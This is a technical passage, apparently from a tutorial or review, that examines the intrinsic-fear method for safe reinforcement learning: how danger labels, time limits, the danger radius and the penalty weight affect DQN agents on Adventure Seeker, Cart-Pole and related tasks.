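The DQN has no such protection, so it can still forget that moving right is bad near the edge while the agent stays on the lower slopes. A high fear score at position 0.96 affects the DQN only if its batches include transitions that end near there.

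With a fear model, an agent that drifts back up the hill can relearn to turn back without another fall. An ordinary DQN that visits position 0.96 and leaves safely gets a higher reward than it would almost anywhere else, so only a fall teaches it to stay away. With the fear model, each step into the danger zone adds a transition with a lower target to the replay buffer, whether or not the agent falls. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent scolding a child for running around with a knife, so that the child learns to stop without stabbing anyone.

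The correction is delayed because the agent acts on its Q-values alone. Saunders and colleagues' classifier can block a catastrophic action when the agent chooses it, but the fear model can only change what the DQN learns afterwards. Suppose the replay buffer holds a million transitions, the DQN trains on 32 of them per step, and the player enters the danger zone for the first time in a long while. After five steps there, the buffer has five new penalised transitions. The DQN will take about 6,000 updates, on average, to draw any of them, and by then the player may have walked over the edge.

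So the method depends on the agent drifting back gradually, with many short visits to the outer part of the danger zone before it falls. Noise and random exploration make such visits likely on Adventure Seeker. If a policy changes abruptly from staying at the foot of the hill to climbing to the top, the penalty will probably come too late to prevent the next fall. It should still shorten the relapse, since each fall now produces several penalised transitions as well as the final one.

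### Labels follow the path the agent took

A state in the danger zone can be labelled safe, because the zone is defined by the shortest path to a catastrophe, while the labels count steps along the path the agent actually took, which may be longer. Suppose the walker on the hill with eleven positions visits 9, 10, 9, 10, 9 and 10, then falls. With a danger radius of 2, the last visit to each position goes into the danger buffer and the four earlier visits go into the safe buffer, even though the walker could always have fallen within two steps from position 9 and one step from position 10.

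Only the safe labels can be wrong. Every danger label agrees with the definition, because a fall within $k_r$ steps shows that a path of at most $k_r$ steps to a fall exists. A safe label shows only that the agent didn't fall within that many steps on that occasion, and such a path may still exist.

The 2016 version calls a state dangerous if it might lead to a catastrophe within a few steps "with substantial probability". This fits the labels better than the shortest-path definition does. On Adventure Seeker, the noise follows a normal distribution and could in principle carry the player over the edge from anywhere in a single step, so the shortest-path definition would put the whole hill in the danger zone. The labels instead reflect how often a fall followed when the agent visited each position, although the fear scores exaggerate this frequency because half of every batch comes from the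 danger buffer.

How often an agent near the edge goes on to fall depends on its policy. A clumsy agent that reaches position 0.96 usually falls, while a skilled one turns round. As the agent improves, its safe visits near the edge can enter the safe buffer, and the fear model then lowers its score for those positions, even if every old disaster is kept. The effect should be small while the agent rarely goes near the edge, but it could be large in a task where the best policy has to pass close to danger repeatedly.

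### What the printed algorithms leave open

Lipton and colleagues revised their paper several times, and the printed algorithm changed between 2016 and 2018, so the method a reader implements depends on which version they copy.

| Detail | 2016 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Event that adds states to the danger buffer | Any end of an episode | A catastrophe state |
| When states enter the safe buffer | When the episode ends | At steps without a catastrophe |
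| Weight on $F(s')$ while the episode continues | Phased in | Full $\lambda$ from the first step |
| Weight on the penalty when the episode ends | Phased in | Phased in |
| Discount factor in the target | Missing | Missing |

The missing discount factor is probably a slip in the notation, although the 2017 version omits it too. The target hardly works without it on Adventure Seeker. A player that never falls collects about 0.9 per step forever, so its undiscounted total is infinite, and the DQN's estimates would keep rising during training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ they level off at about 90. Because of the omission, a reader has to choose the value of $\gamma$, and a penalty weight that works with one value may be too large or too small with another.

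Because of the difference in phase-in, the 2018 rule can teach the agent early in training that falling is much better than surviving near the edge. Suppose training has reached step 100 of a 1,000-step phase-in, so that $\lambda_t$ is 4, a tenth of its final value, and the DQN's estimates are still close to 0. Under the 2016 rule, arriving safely at a position with a reward of 0.96 and a fear score of 0.8 has a target of about $0.96 - 3.2 = -2.24$. Falling with a reward of 1 has a target of $1 - 4 = -3$, so surviving is better. Under the 2018 rule, the fall still has a target of −3, but the safe arrival has a target of $0.96 - 32 = -31.04$.

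An untrained fear model makes this worse. Its weights start close to 0, so it gives every state a score of about 0.5. At full weight, the agent then loses 20 per step for as long as it survives, while a fall subtracts at most 40 and ends the penalties. Phasing in both penalties doesn't fully remove the incentive to fall, but it keeps the penalties small while the fear model learns to tell states apart. The 2016 rule is therefore safer to implement. It also matches the stated purpose of the phase-in, which Lipton and colleagues added because a fear model with too wide a radius can initially predict danger everywhere.

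The two rules for storing safe states each have a drawback. In the 2016 version, states enter the safe buffer only at the end of an episode. Once an agent on Adventure Seeker has learned never to fall, its episode never ends, and the buffer receives no more states. The fear model then keeps training on safe states from the agent's early policies and gets no examples of the states the agent now visits. If those states differ from everything in the safe buffer, their scores could be badly wrong.

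The 2018 version avoids this by adding states to the safe buffer during the episode. At each step without a catastrophe, it adds every state from the start of the episode up to the one just outside the danger radius. If implemented literally, this would add the same early states repeatedly. An episode of 200 steps with a danger radius of 20 would put about 16,000 entries into the safe buffer, most of them copies from the start of the episode. A sensible implementation would add only one state per step, the one that has just passed out of the danger radius. Any later catastrophe would be too many steps away to put that visit into the danger buffer.

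Several smaller choices remain:

- The 2016 text says that the last $k_r$ states before a catastrophe are dangerous, but its printed algorithm adds the states from $s_{t-k_r}$ to $s_t$, which makes $k_r + 1$. For a radius of 5, that is six states instead of five.
- The fear model can't form a half-and-half batch until both buffers contain something. The printed algorithm gives no rule for this period. The simplest one is to set the penalty to 0 until then.
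- The printed target takes its largest Q-value from the DQN's current weights. Many DQN programs use an older copy of the network for this, to keep the targets steadier. Either will do, as long as the agents with and without fear use the same one.

### When an episode ends without a catastrophe

A reproduction is most likely to go wrong in how it handles episodes that end without a catastrophe. In the 2016 version, "a catastrophe is simply the terminal state" on both Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole. This is right for Adventure Seeker, where only a fall ends the episode, but on Cart-Pole it depends on whether the program imposes a time limit.

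Lipton and colleagues used CartPole-v0 from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. According to *Cart Pole*, in the documentation for Gym's successor, Gymnasium, an episode ends in failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Episodes also end after 200 steps, or 500 in CartPole-v1, so in CartPole-v0 an agent that balances the pole perfectly still reaches the end of an episode every 200 steps. EnvPool, another library of environments, gives the same limits and sets the target score for CartPole-v0 at 195.

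If the algorithm treats that ending as a catastrophe, it penalises the agent for succeeding. With a danger radius of 20, it puts the last tenth of every perfect episode into the danger buffer, although the pole was upright throughout. The fear model cannot distinguish these states from safe ones, because the agent's observations do not include the time left.

The false labels also accumulate fastest when the agent is doing well. Suppose it drops the pole 300 times early in training, which puts at most 6,000 states in the danger buffer, and then balances the pole perfectly for a million steps. The time limit ends 5,000 episodes during those steps and adds 100,000 false danger states. About 94% of the danger buffer then consists of states in which the pole is upright, and only about one of the 16 danger states in each fear batch comes from a real failure. The danger buffer is supposed to keep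 successful experience from crowding out examples of failure, but the same crowding now happens inside the buffer.

Treating the time limit as a real ending also makes the DQN's targets wrong. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the pole up forever is worth 100. If the time limit stops an episode while the pole is upright and the algorithm subtracts a penalty of 40, the target for that last step is $1 - 40 = -39$. The same push from almost the same position earlier in the episode has a target near 100, minus a small penalty. Even without a fear model, the last step's target drops to 1 if the DQN treats the time limit as a real ending. Mishandled time limits may therefore be another reason a DQN keeps failing on Cart-Pole, besides forgetting, churn and oscillation.

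It's unclear how Lipton and colleagues handled the limit. They report that their better Cart-Pole agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes. With a limit of 200 steps, at least 5,000 episodes would end in every million steps, so they must have either removed the limit or left timeouts out of their count. In the second case, the algorithm could still have used timeouts as danger labels.

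Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending when the task itself has no time limit. Gym made this mistake easy by applying a default limit to all its environments and reporting a timeout as the end of the episode. The right correction depends on the goal. If the agent should do as well as possible within a fixed time, it needs the time remaining as an input, because that time is part of the state. If the agent should keep going indefinitely and the limit only restarts it from varied positions, the target should include the value of the next state at a timeout, as it does at any other step. Balancing a pole is normally a task of the second kind.

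In one experiment, PPO trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using episodes of only 200 steps. With the corrected targets, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps. An agent can therefore learn to survive for much longer than its training episodes last, provided that the training program handles the ends of those episodes properly.

In their second experiment, on replay buffers, Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which an agent with a table of Q-values crosses a grid, with a limit of 200 steps per episode. When the agent treated timeouts as real endings, larger buffers quickly made its performance worse. After the correction, the agent learned much faster and buffer size had almost no effect. They explain that how often timeouts occur depends on the agent's behaviour, so old transitions stop matching the current situation. A danger buffer that never deletes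 anything would be an extreme case. If timeouts aren't corrected first, enlarging the replay buffer to test for forgetting may therefore harm performance for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

Intrinsic fear needs one more distinction, because some episodes really do end without a catastrophe, for instance when the agent reaches a goal. A target that covers all these cases is

$$y = \begin{cases} r - \lambda_t & \text{if a catastrophe ends the episode} \\ r & \text{if the episode really ends in any other way} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda_t F(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

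Only episodes that end in catastrophe should add states to the danger buffer. When an episode ends in success or at a timeout, its last $k_r$ states are harder to classify. The pole may have been about to fall when time ran out, so it is safer to leave those states out of both buffers.

In games with several lives, losing one is a catastrophe that doesn't end the episode. The 2018 algorithm would put the states before a lost life into the danger buffer, but it subtracts the full $\lambda$ only when the episode ends. After losing a life, the player often reappears somewhere safe, where the fear score is low, so the step that lost the life might carry almost no penalty. The simplest solution is to treat each lost life as the end of an episode when computing the targets, while letting the game continue.

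## Choosing the danger radius

A fear penalty can help only if it applies while the agent can still avoid the catastrophe. That depends mainly on the danger radius $k_r$, which is how many of the steps before a catastrophe the algorithm labels dangerous.

### Too narrow or too wide

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't a disaster yet but every sequence of actions from it ends in one. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. Suppose the car drives at 15 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and chooses an action ten times a second. It needs 30 steps and 22.5 metres to stop. If it never brakes, it enters an irrecoverable state 15 steps before the collision. If it brakes slightly too late, it may spend almost 30 steps in irrecoverable states.

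With a radius of 10, the danger buffer would contain only states in which the crash was already unavoidable. Penalising those states only lowers the value of the actions that lead into them, which a larger penalty on the crash itself would also do. The agent also can't relearn caution without crashing, because every visit to the penalised states ends in a crash. Lipton and colleagues report that intrinsic fear doesn't seem to help when the radius is this small.

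Thomas and colleagues assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to disaster within a fixed number of steps, $H^*$. For this car, $H^*$ is about 30. If a task has no randomness and satisfies the assumption, any state more than $H^*$ steps before a disaster was still recoverable. A radius above $H^*$ therefore puts some recoverable states into the danger buffer.

A radius of 600 steps would cause the opposite problem, because the danger buffer would hold the last minute before each crash, and most of that minute is ordinary driving. The fear model would then give ordinary driving a substantial score, and even a good policy would spend much of its time in the danger zone. This would violate the assumption behind intrinsic fear that a good policy spends little time there.

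A wider radius also gives the fear model fewer examples of the last moments before a catastrophe. With a radius of 5, all 16 danger states in a fear batch of 32 come from the last five steps, compared with about four at a radius of 20.

### Graded scores on Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues first trained their Cart-Pole agents with a short radius, and the results varied greatly between runs. Some agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps and had a few hundred catastrophes, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN, but others failed.

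In the failing runs, the fear score rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the more successful runs, it was often between 0.1 and 0.5. After seeing this, Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20.

They suspect that graded scores help because they tell the DQN which states are mildly dangerous and which are close to failure. A longer radius produces more of these intermediate scores. Ten or twenty steps before a failure, the pole often looks much as it did on other occasions when the agent recovered, so similar states end up in both buffers. Suppose a certain kind of state makes up a share $d$ of the danger buffer and a share $s$ of the safe buffer. Since half of each batch comes from each buffer, the score that minimises the fear model's loss is

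$$F = \frac{d}{d + s}$$

If slightly tilted poles make up 2% of the danger buffer and 8% of the safe buffer, their score is 0.2. If steeply tilted poles make up 10% of the danger buffer and 0.1% of the safe buffer, their score is 0.99. The penalty grows as the pole tilts further, and a push that slightly straightens the pole lowers the penalty on the next step. If the score instead jumps from 0 to 1 just before the fall, the agent gets no such feedback while the pole is still easy to save.

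The explanation is plausible, but the comparison between runs doesn't establish it. An agent that often rescues a tilting pole puts more tilted states into the safe buffer, which lowers their scores into the middle range. The graded scores may therefore be a result of success instead of its cause. Lengthening the radius doesn't settle the question, because it also makes the penalty start earlier. A better test would keep the radius at 20 but round every score to 0 or 1 before subtracting the penalty. If agents then failed more often, that would support the explanation.

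### When every state looks dangerous

With the longer radius, every state from many early Cart-Pole episodes went into the danger buffer, because those episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps. Lipton and colleagues report in the 2016 version of the paper that this made training diverge.

A vicious circle could explain this. If the fear score is close to 1 everywhere, the agent has the same incentive to fail quickly as it does with an untrained fear model. Episodes then stay short, so every new state also gets a danger label. Phasing in the penalty gives the agent time to get past 20 steps before the penalty reaches full strength.

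Another possible safeguard is to start with a small radius and widen it as episodes get longer. The program should then keep whole failed episodes and record how many steps before the catastrophe each state occurred, so that it can relabel old states whenever the radius changes without needing new catastrophes.

### Evidence from other prediction horizons

Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 on Cart-Pole and 5 on Adventure Seeker and the three Atari games (Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway). They say that a wider radius than they expected often worked best. But they report no systematic comparison of radii, so other values may work better than these.

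*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), a later paper on learned fear, doesn't show how to choose the radius. It builds its danger examples by moving the agent towards a hazard within three actions, and it varies the threshold for fear from 0.25 to 0.95 rather than the number of steps.

Several other safety methods require choosing how many steps to look ahead. Thomas and colleagues' agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to imagine short sequences of future steps, with a large penalty for any disaster. Ideally the imagined sequences are longer than $H^*$, but each imperfect prediction is the input to the next, so errors grow with length. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps on simulated robots and found that 10 worked slightly better.

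They also show why a penalty for the disaster alone is harder to rely on when the irrecoverable stretch is long. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, their formula requires a total penalty of about 5 when $H^*$ is 5, and about 22 when $H^*$ is 20. The penalty must be larger because the agent can collect more reward before a later disaster and discounts the penalty more heavily. A fear penalty shortens the delay before the agent is penalised if the radius reaches back to the start of the stretch.

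*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) uses a *shield*, a filter that replaces a dangerous action before the agent takes it. The shield allows an action only if some sequence of later actions would keep the agent safe for a fixed number of steps, the horizon. A horizon of one step was too short, five steps was a good default, and very long horizons increased safety violations on several tasks. The shield relies on a linear approximation of the environment that is accurate only near the current state, which limits the useful horizon.

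Both methods support a radius of more than a step or two. They are weaker evidence about the upper limit, because errors in a learned model of the environment affect their long predictions. A fear model avoids these errors because its labels come from real episodes.

In the closest comparison, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fail within the next $H$ steps (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*). Like the fear model, the network learned from separate buffers of safe and unsafe states, but its output controlled a shield instead of a penalty. They trained it on flat ground and tested it under stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground, with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps.

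Ju and colleagues found that a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. Longer horizons could warn of trouble earlier, but they made the labels noisier and the network harder to train. With 50 steps, the shield tended to become too cautious under unfamiliar conditions, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate. A fear model with a very wide radius could have a similar problem. It might be worse there, because intrinsic fear gives every state within the radius the same weight in training, while Ju and colleagues give less weight to unsafe states further from a failure. Their weight is about 0.28 at 25 steps before the failure and about 0.08 at 50.

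Ju and colleagues also compared their network with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots. SafeFall labels only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe, which is five steps at 50 steps per second. Its predictions were close to all-or-nothing, while the new network's scores changed more gradually.

| Average warning before a failure | Flat ground | Uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
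| Ju and colleagues' network | 30 steps | 25 steps |
| SafeFall | 12 steps | 17 steps |

The shield also worked better against pushes when it used the new network, though the two predictors did about equally well under noisy actions. This resembles the difference between the successful and failing Cart-Pole runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graded scores, however, because the new network differed in other ways, such as combining several predictors and taking a pessimistic average. The paper's list of settings also gives a horizon of 5 instead of the recommended 25, without explaining the difference.

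### A procedure for setting the radius

These results suggest the following way to choose a radius for a new task:

1. **Estimate how many steps recovery takes.** In a simulator, restart failed episodes from 1, 2, 3 or more steps before the catastrophe and let the best available controller take over. Find how far back it has to start before it usually survives. If the simulator can't restart from a chosen state, a physical estimate such as the car's stopping time will do.
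2. **Set the radius above that number.** Twice the number is a reasonable first guess, since it leaves about as many recoverable states in the danger buffer as hopeless ones.
3. **Inspect the scores along failed episodes.** Use episodes that the fear model didn't train on, and plot its score against the number of steps left. The score should start to rise while recovery is still possible. If it stays near 0 until the agent is doomed, the radius is probably too small. If it is high from the start of a long episode, the radius is probably too large.
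4. **Check how often a good policy enters the danger zone.** Run the best available policy without random exploration and count the steps it spends in states with high scores. If that share is large, try a smaller radius.

The third step does not require retraining the agent. A designer can train fear models with several radii on the same stored episodes and compare their scores before choosing a radius.

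The estimate in the first step should cover every kind of failure. On Cart-Pole, an agent can often correct a small tilt with a few pushes, but a cart drifting towards the edge of the screen takes longer to turn round. The agent has to push the cart further outwards, so that the pole leans inwards, before it can bring the cart back without dropping the pole. A radius based only on falling poles could be too short for a drifting cart.

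The second and fourth steps sometimes conflict, because even the smallest radius that leaves the agent time to recover includes states a good policy needs to visit. No choice of radius will fix this, because the task violates the assumption behind intrinsic fear.

### The procedure on Adventure Seeker

Adventure Seeker is a hard case for the fourth step because its reward is highest right next to the cliff. But recovery is quick, because the player has no momentum and can turn round in a single step. From position 0.99, a step to the left ends in a fall only if the noise exceeds 0.02, which happens about 2% of the time. From 0.97, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. A radius of 5 therefore leaves plenty of room to recover.

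For a player that always goes right, the last five states before a fall lie roughly between 0.95 and 1. Noise makes this boundary gradual. By a rough calculation, the player falls within five steps about 20% of the time from 0.93, half the time from 0.95 and 85% of the time from 0.97. Similar positions therefore enter both buffers, so the fear model can learn graded scores even with this short radius.

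A player that goes right below 0.9 and left above it spends less than one step in 5,000 above 0.95, so it satisfies the assumption well. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the best turning point is around 0.95. A player that turns there earns about 5% more but spends about half its steps above 0.95. A fear penalty would probably push it back down the hill and slightly reduce its reward.

With a radius of 20, the danger zone would start at around 0.8, and the player that turns at 0.9 would spend almost all its time in the zone. To stay as far from the wider zone as it did from the narrow one, the player would have to turn at about 0.75 and give up a sixth of its reward.

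## Choosing the penalty weight

The danger radius determines where the agent pays a fear penalty, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how much it pays there. Lipton and colleagues used very different settings on different tasks:

| Task | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Phase-in length $k_\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 40 | 1,000 steps |
| Cart-Pole | Not stated | 1,000,000 steps |
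| Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway | 0.5 | Not stated |

During the phase-in, which gives the fear model time to learn, the weight at step $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \min\left(\lambda, \frac{\lambda t}{k_\lambda}\right)$$

On Adventure Seeker it is 20 at step 500 and 40 from step 1,000 onwards.

The fear model can learn only if the agent has some catastrophes during the phase-in. In Adventure Seeker, a player that starts in the middle of the hill and moves at random takes about 1,250 steps on average to fall off either end. If the agent explores heavily at the start, the penalty could therefore reach full strength before the danger buffer contains any falls. A safer rule would start counting phase-in steps only after a fixed number of catastrophes, such as 20.

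### The weight compared with rewards and Q-values

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward and $\lambda$ by ten, all the Q-values become ten times larger and the best policy stays the same. A weight of 0.5 would hardly matter in a game that awards 100 points per target. If the Atari agents trained on rewards clipped to 1 and −1, as Mnih and colleagues' did, the same weight would cancel half of the reward for scoring when the fear score is 1.

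On Adventure Seeker, the reward is at most 1 per step, so with $\lambda = 40$ a fear score of 0.025 cancels the largest possible reward. The weight looks less extreme next to the Q-values, which are around 90 with a discount factor of 0.99. One step at a fear score of 1 subtracts 40, a little under half of the agent's expected discounted return.

An agent with exact Q-values would need a weight far smaller than 40. Suppose the danger zone starts at position 0.95 and the fear score is 1 inside it and 0 outside. Turning round at 0.95 instead of 0.9 earns about 0.05 more per step but puts the player in the zone about half the time, so any weight above about 0.1 makes turning at 0.9 the better policy. But a DQN's Q-values are not exact, and a 1% error in a Q-value of 90 is 0.9, which would hide the effect of such a small weight. This may be why a weight of 40 worked, although Lipton and colleagues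 don't explain how they chose it.

A large weight can also make falling better than surviving, even after the phase-in. With $\lambda = 40$, staying forever at positions with a reward of 0.9 and a fear score of $F$ is worth $(0.9 - 40F)/(1 - 0.99)$, while a fall has a target of about $1 - 40 = -39$. The fall is better once $F$ exceeds about 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.5$, survival is better at every fear score, because the reward stays positive even after the full penalty. On Adventure Seeker the problem should disappear once the fear model works, since low-fear positions are only a few steps away. It would be more serious in a task where the agent can't leave the danger zone quickly, or where the fear model gives ordinary states a score of a few per cent.

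### The most that the penalty can cost

Adding a penalty to the reward can change which policy is best. For the 2018 version of intrinsic fear, Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose as a result. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a policy which is optimal without the penalty spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone. Then the policy which is optimal with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ earns, on average, at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ less per step in the original task.

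To see why, let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward per step of a policy $\pi$, not counting any penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy without the penalty and $\tilde\pi$ the optimal policy with it. The fear score is 0 outside the zone and at most 1 inside it.

1. The original optimum pays at most $\lambda$ on each step in the zone and nothing elsewhere. Its average after the penalty is therefore at least $J(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$.
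2. No policy has a higher average after the penalty than $\tilde\pi$. Its average after the penalty is therefore also at least $J(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$.
3. The penalty can only lower an average, so $J(\tilde\pi)$ is at least as large as the average of $\tilde\pi$ after the penalty.

Together, these steps give

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

If the optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in the zone ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), the loss with the Atari weight of 0.5 is at most 0.05 per step. With a weight of 40, the bound reaches 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.025. The theorem guarantees nothing at that point, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no policy could lose more than 1 per step anyway.

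Q-learning maximises a discounted sum rather than an average, but the same argument works if $\varepsilon$ discounts later steps in the same way. The loss in total discounted reward is then at most $\lambda\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 5 points out of a possible 100.

### The weight as a price

The proof also shows what the agent gets in return for the lost reward. Assume that the fear score is exactly 1 throughout the zone and 0 outside it, and let $z(\pi)$ be the fraction of time that a policy spends in the zone. Since $\tilde\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ after the penalty,

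$$J(\tilde\pi) - \lambda z(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - \lambda z(\pi^*)$$

and rearranging this gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \lambda\,\bigl[z(\pi^*) - z(\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

The left side can't be negative, because $\pi^*$ earns the most reward in the original task. The right side can't be negative either, so the penalised optimum spends no more time in the danger zone than the original optimum.

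The weight therefore limits how much average reward the optimal policy under the penalty gives up to spend less time in the zone. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives up at most 0.005 for each percentage point less time in the zone. With $\lambda = 40$, the limit is 0.4 per percentage point, which is a large part of the average reward the agent can obtain. Comparing the optimal policies for two different weights in the same way shows that a higher weight never leads to more time in the zone.

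The same argument works from any policy $\pi$, not just the original optimum, so the penalised optimum earns at least $J(\pi) - \lambda z(\pi)$. On Adventure Seeker, the player that turns at 0.95 spends half its time in the zone, so its $\lambda\varepsilon$ is 20, too large to be a useful bound. But the player that turns at 0.9 earns about 0.9 per step and is in the zone less than once in 5,000 steps, so its penalty averages less than 0.008 per step. The penalised optimum therefore earns at least about 0.892 per step, only about 0.05 less than the player that turns at 0.95. A large weight can do little harm if some good policy stays almost entirely outside the zone.

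### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem limits how much return the agent can lose because of the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty helps. It holds even when the weight is 0, and the agent is then no safer than without the penalty.

It also compares optimal policies. A DQN may never find one, or may find one and drift away from it, and the theorem doesn't show that the penalty prevents either. Nor does it cover catastrophes during learning. An agent could fall ten thousand times before it reached the penalised optimum without contradicting the theorem. (Lipton and colleagues have a separate bound for a fear model that makes errors.)

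Spending less time in the danger zone doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes. Suppose the walker can follow a firm path along the cliff for 100 steps, always one step from the edge, or cross a rotten bridge in 5 steps with a one in ten chance of falling. If the fear score is 1 throughout the zone, the total penalty is $100\lambda$ for the path and about $5.1\lambda$ on average for the bridge, so the walker will choose the bridge if the weight is large enough. A trained fear model would probably do better here than an exact one, because if the walker never falls from the path, all the path's states go into the safe buffer.

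The designer usually doesn't know $\varepsilon$ either, because that requires knowing an optimal policy. The 2017 version of the theorem assumed that $\varepsilon$ is 0. An optimal policy that never enters the zone incurs no penalty, and the penalty can't raise any other policy's total, so the optimal policy stays optimal whatever the weight. But few tasks satisfy the assumption exactly. In Seaquest, for example, the player scores by shooting fish and dies by touching one, so a good player will often be close to death. The 2018 theorem is more useful because it allows for visits to the zone and bounds the resulting loss in return.

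### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Another kind of reward shaping preserves the optimal policies without any assumption about where they go. It uses a *potential function* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless one makes further assumptions about the task. Intrinsic fear relies on the assumption that good policies rarely enter the danger zone.

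The guarantee holds because the extra rewards cancel out. Over an endless run starting in $s_0$, the discounted sum is

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

as long as $\Phi$ stays within fixed limits. Every policy gets the same total from the same starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the result, illustrates what can happen when the rewards don't cancel. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward again on every lap.

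A fear score can serve as a potential, for example $\Phi(s) = -40F(s)$ with $\gamma = 0.99$. A player that moves from a safe position to one with a fear score of 0.8 then receives a penalty of 31.68. If it leaves on the next step, it gets back 32, which is worth 31.68 after discounting. If it stays indefinitely, it gets back 0.32 per step, which also adds up to 31.68 after discounting. The initial penalty is cancelled in both cases, whereas intrinsic fear penalises the player for every step in the danger zone and never returns the penalty.

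Intrinsic fear is probably more useful than potential-based shaping for a DQN that keeps drifting towards a cliff. Klassen's proof shows that potential-based shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the Q-value of every action in state $s$, so the gap between going left and going right is unchanged once the values have settled. In the earlier worked update on Adventure Seeker, intrinsic fear put going left ahead by almost 12, whereas potential-based shaping would eventually leave going right ahead by 0.02.

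Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason to doubt that a potential would protect against relapses. It proves that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial Q-values include the potential. The shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience can correct, which is desirable when the potential is a rough guess but less so when it is meant to keep an agent away from catastrophe for millions of steps.

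The end of an episode needs special care. If the potential of the final state is 0, a player that falls from a position with a fear score of 0.8 gets its deposit of 32 back at the moment of the fall. If the potential after a fall is $-\lambda$ instead, the extra rewards in an episode that ends at step $T$ add up to

$$-\gamma^T\lambda - \Phi(s_0)$$

This is equivalent to a single penalty of $\lambda$ for the fall, with most of it applied earlier, as the agent approaches the edge. This design would discourage catastrophes without discouraging safe visits to the danger zone. But the cancellation requires a fixed potential, and a fear model changes as it trains.

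### Rare accidents require enormous penalties

A small weight limits the drawbacks of a penalty, but if the weight is too small, a policy that leads to disasters can still earn the most reward. The rarer the disaster should become, the larger the penalty has to be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, study a car whose total reward for a manoeuvre lies between −1 and 1, unless there is an accident, which gives $-r$. An accident with probability $p$ lowers the expected reward by about $pr$, so they conclude that $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$, since otherwise accidents hardly affect the average.

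Suppose a reckless way of overtaking earns 0.5 more than a careful one because it succeeds more often, but causes an accident with probability $p$ of one in a billion. The careful driver has the higher expected reward only if the accident penalty $r$ is above 500 million. At that penalty, the variance of the reward is about $pr^2$, or 250 million, so the standard deviation is almost 16,000. Estimating the average reward to within 0.5 would take about a billion attempts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that a learner needs $1/p$ attempts on average to experience one accident.

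A fear penalty reduces the variance because near misses are more common than accidents. If the reckless driver has 1,000 near misses for every accident and the fear model scores each of them close to 1, a penalty of 500,000 per near miss has about the same effect on the average as a penalty of 500 million per accident. The variance falls to 250,000, and a million attempts are enough. But the fear model has to learn from accidents first, so intrinsic fear helps most with disasters that happen often early in training and should become rare later.

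Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the reward. The learned part of their policy sets the car's aims, such as its target speed, its position in the lane and which vehicles to give way to. A planner that doesn't learn then finds a path that serves these aims while obeying hard limits, such as keeping away from the predicted positions of other cars. They demonstrated the system on a difficult merge in a simulator but did not compare it with other methods. Someone must also write down the limits in advance, which intrinsic fear is meant to avoid.

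### The smallest sufficient penalty

Accidents in many tasks are nowhere near as rare as one in a billion, and a moderate penalty may then be enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent as safe as the task allows, whatever its other rewards. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. An agent that reaches an unsafe state should receive a reward just below

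$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

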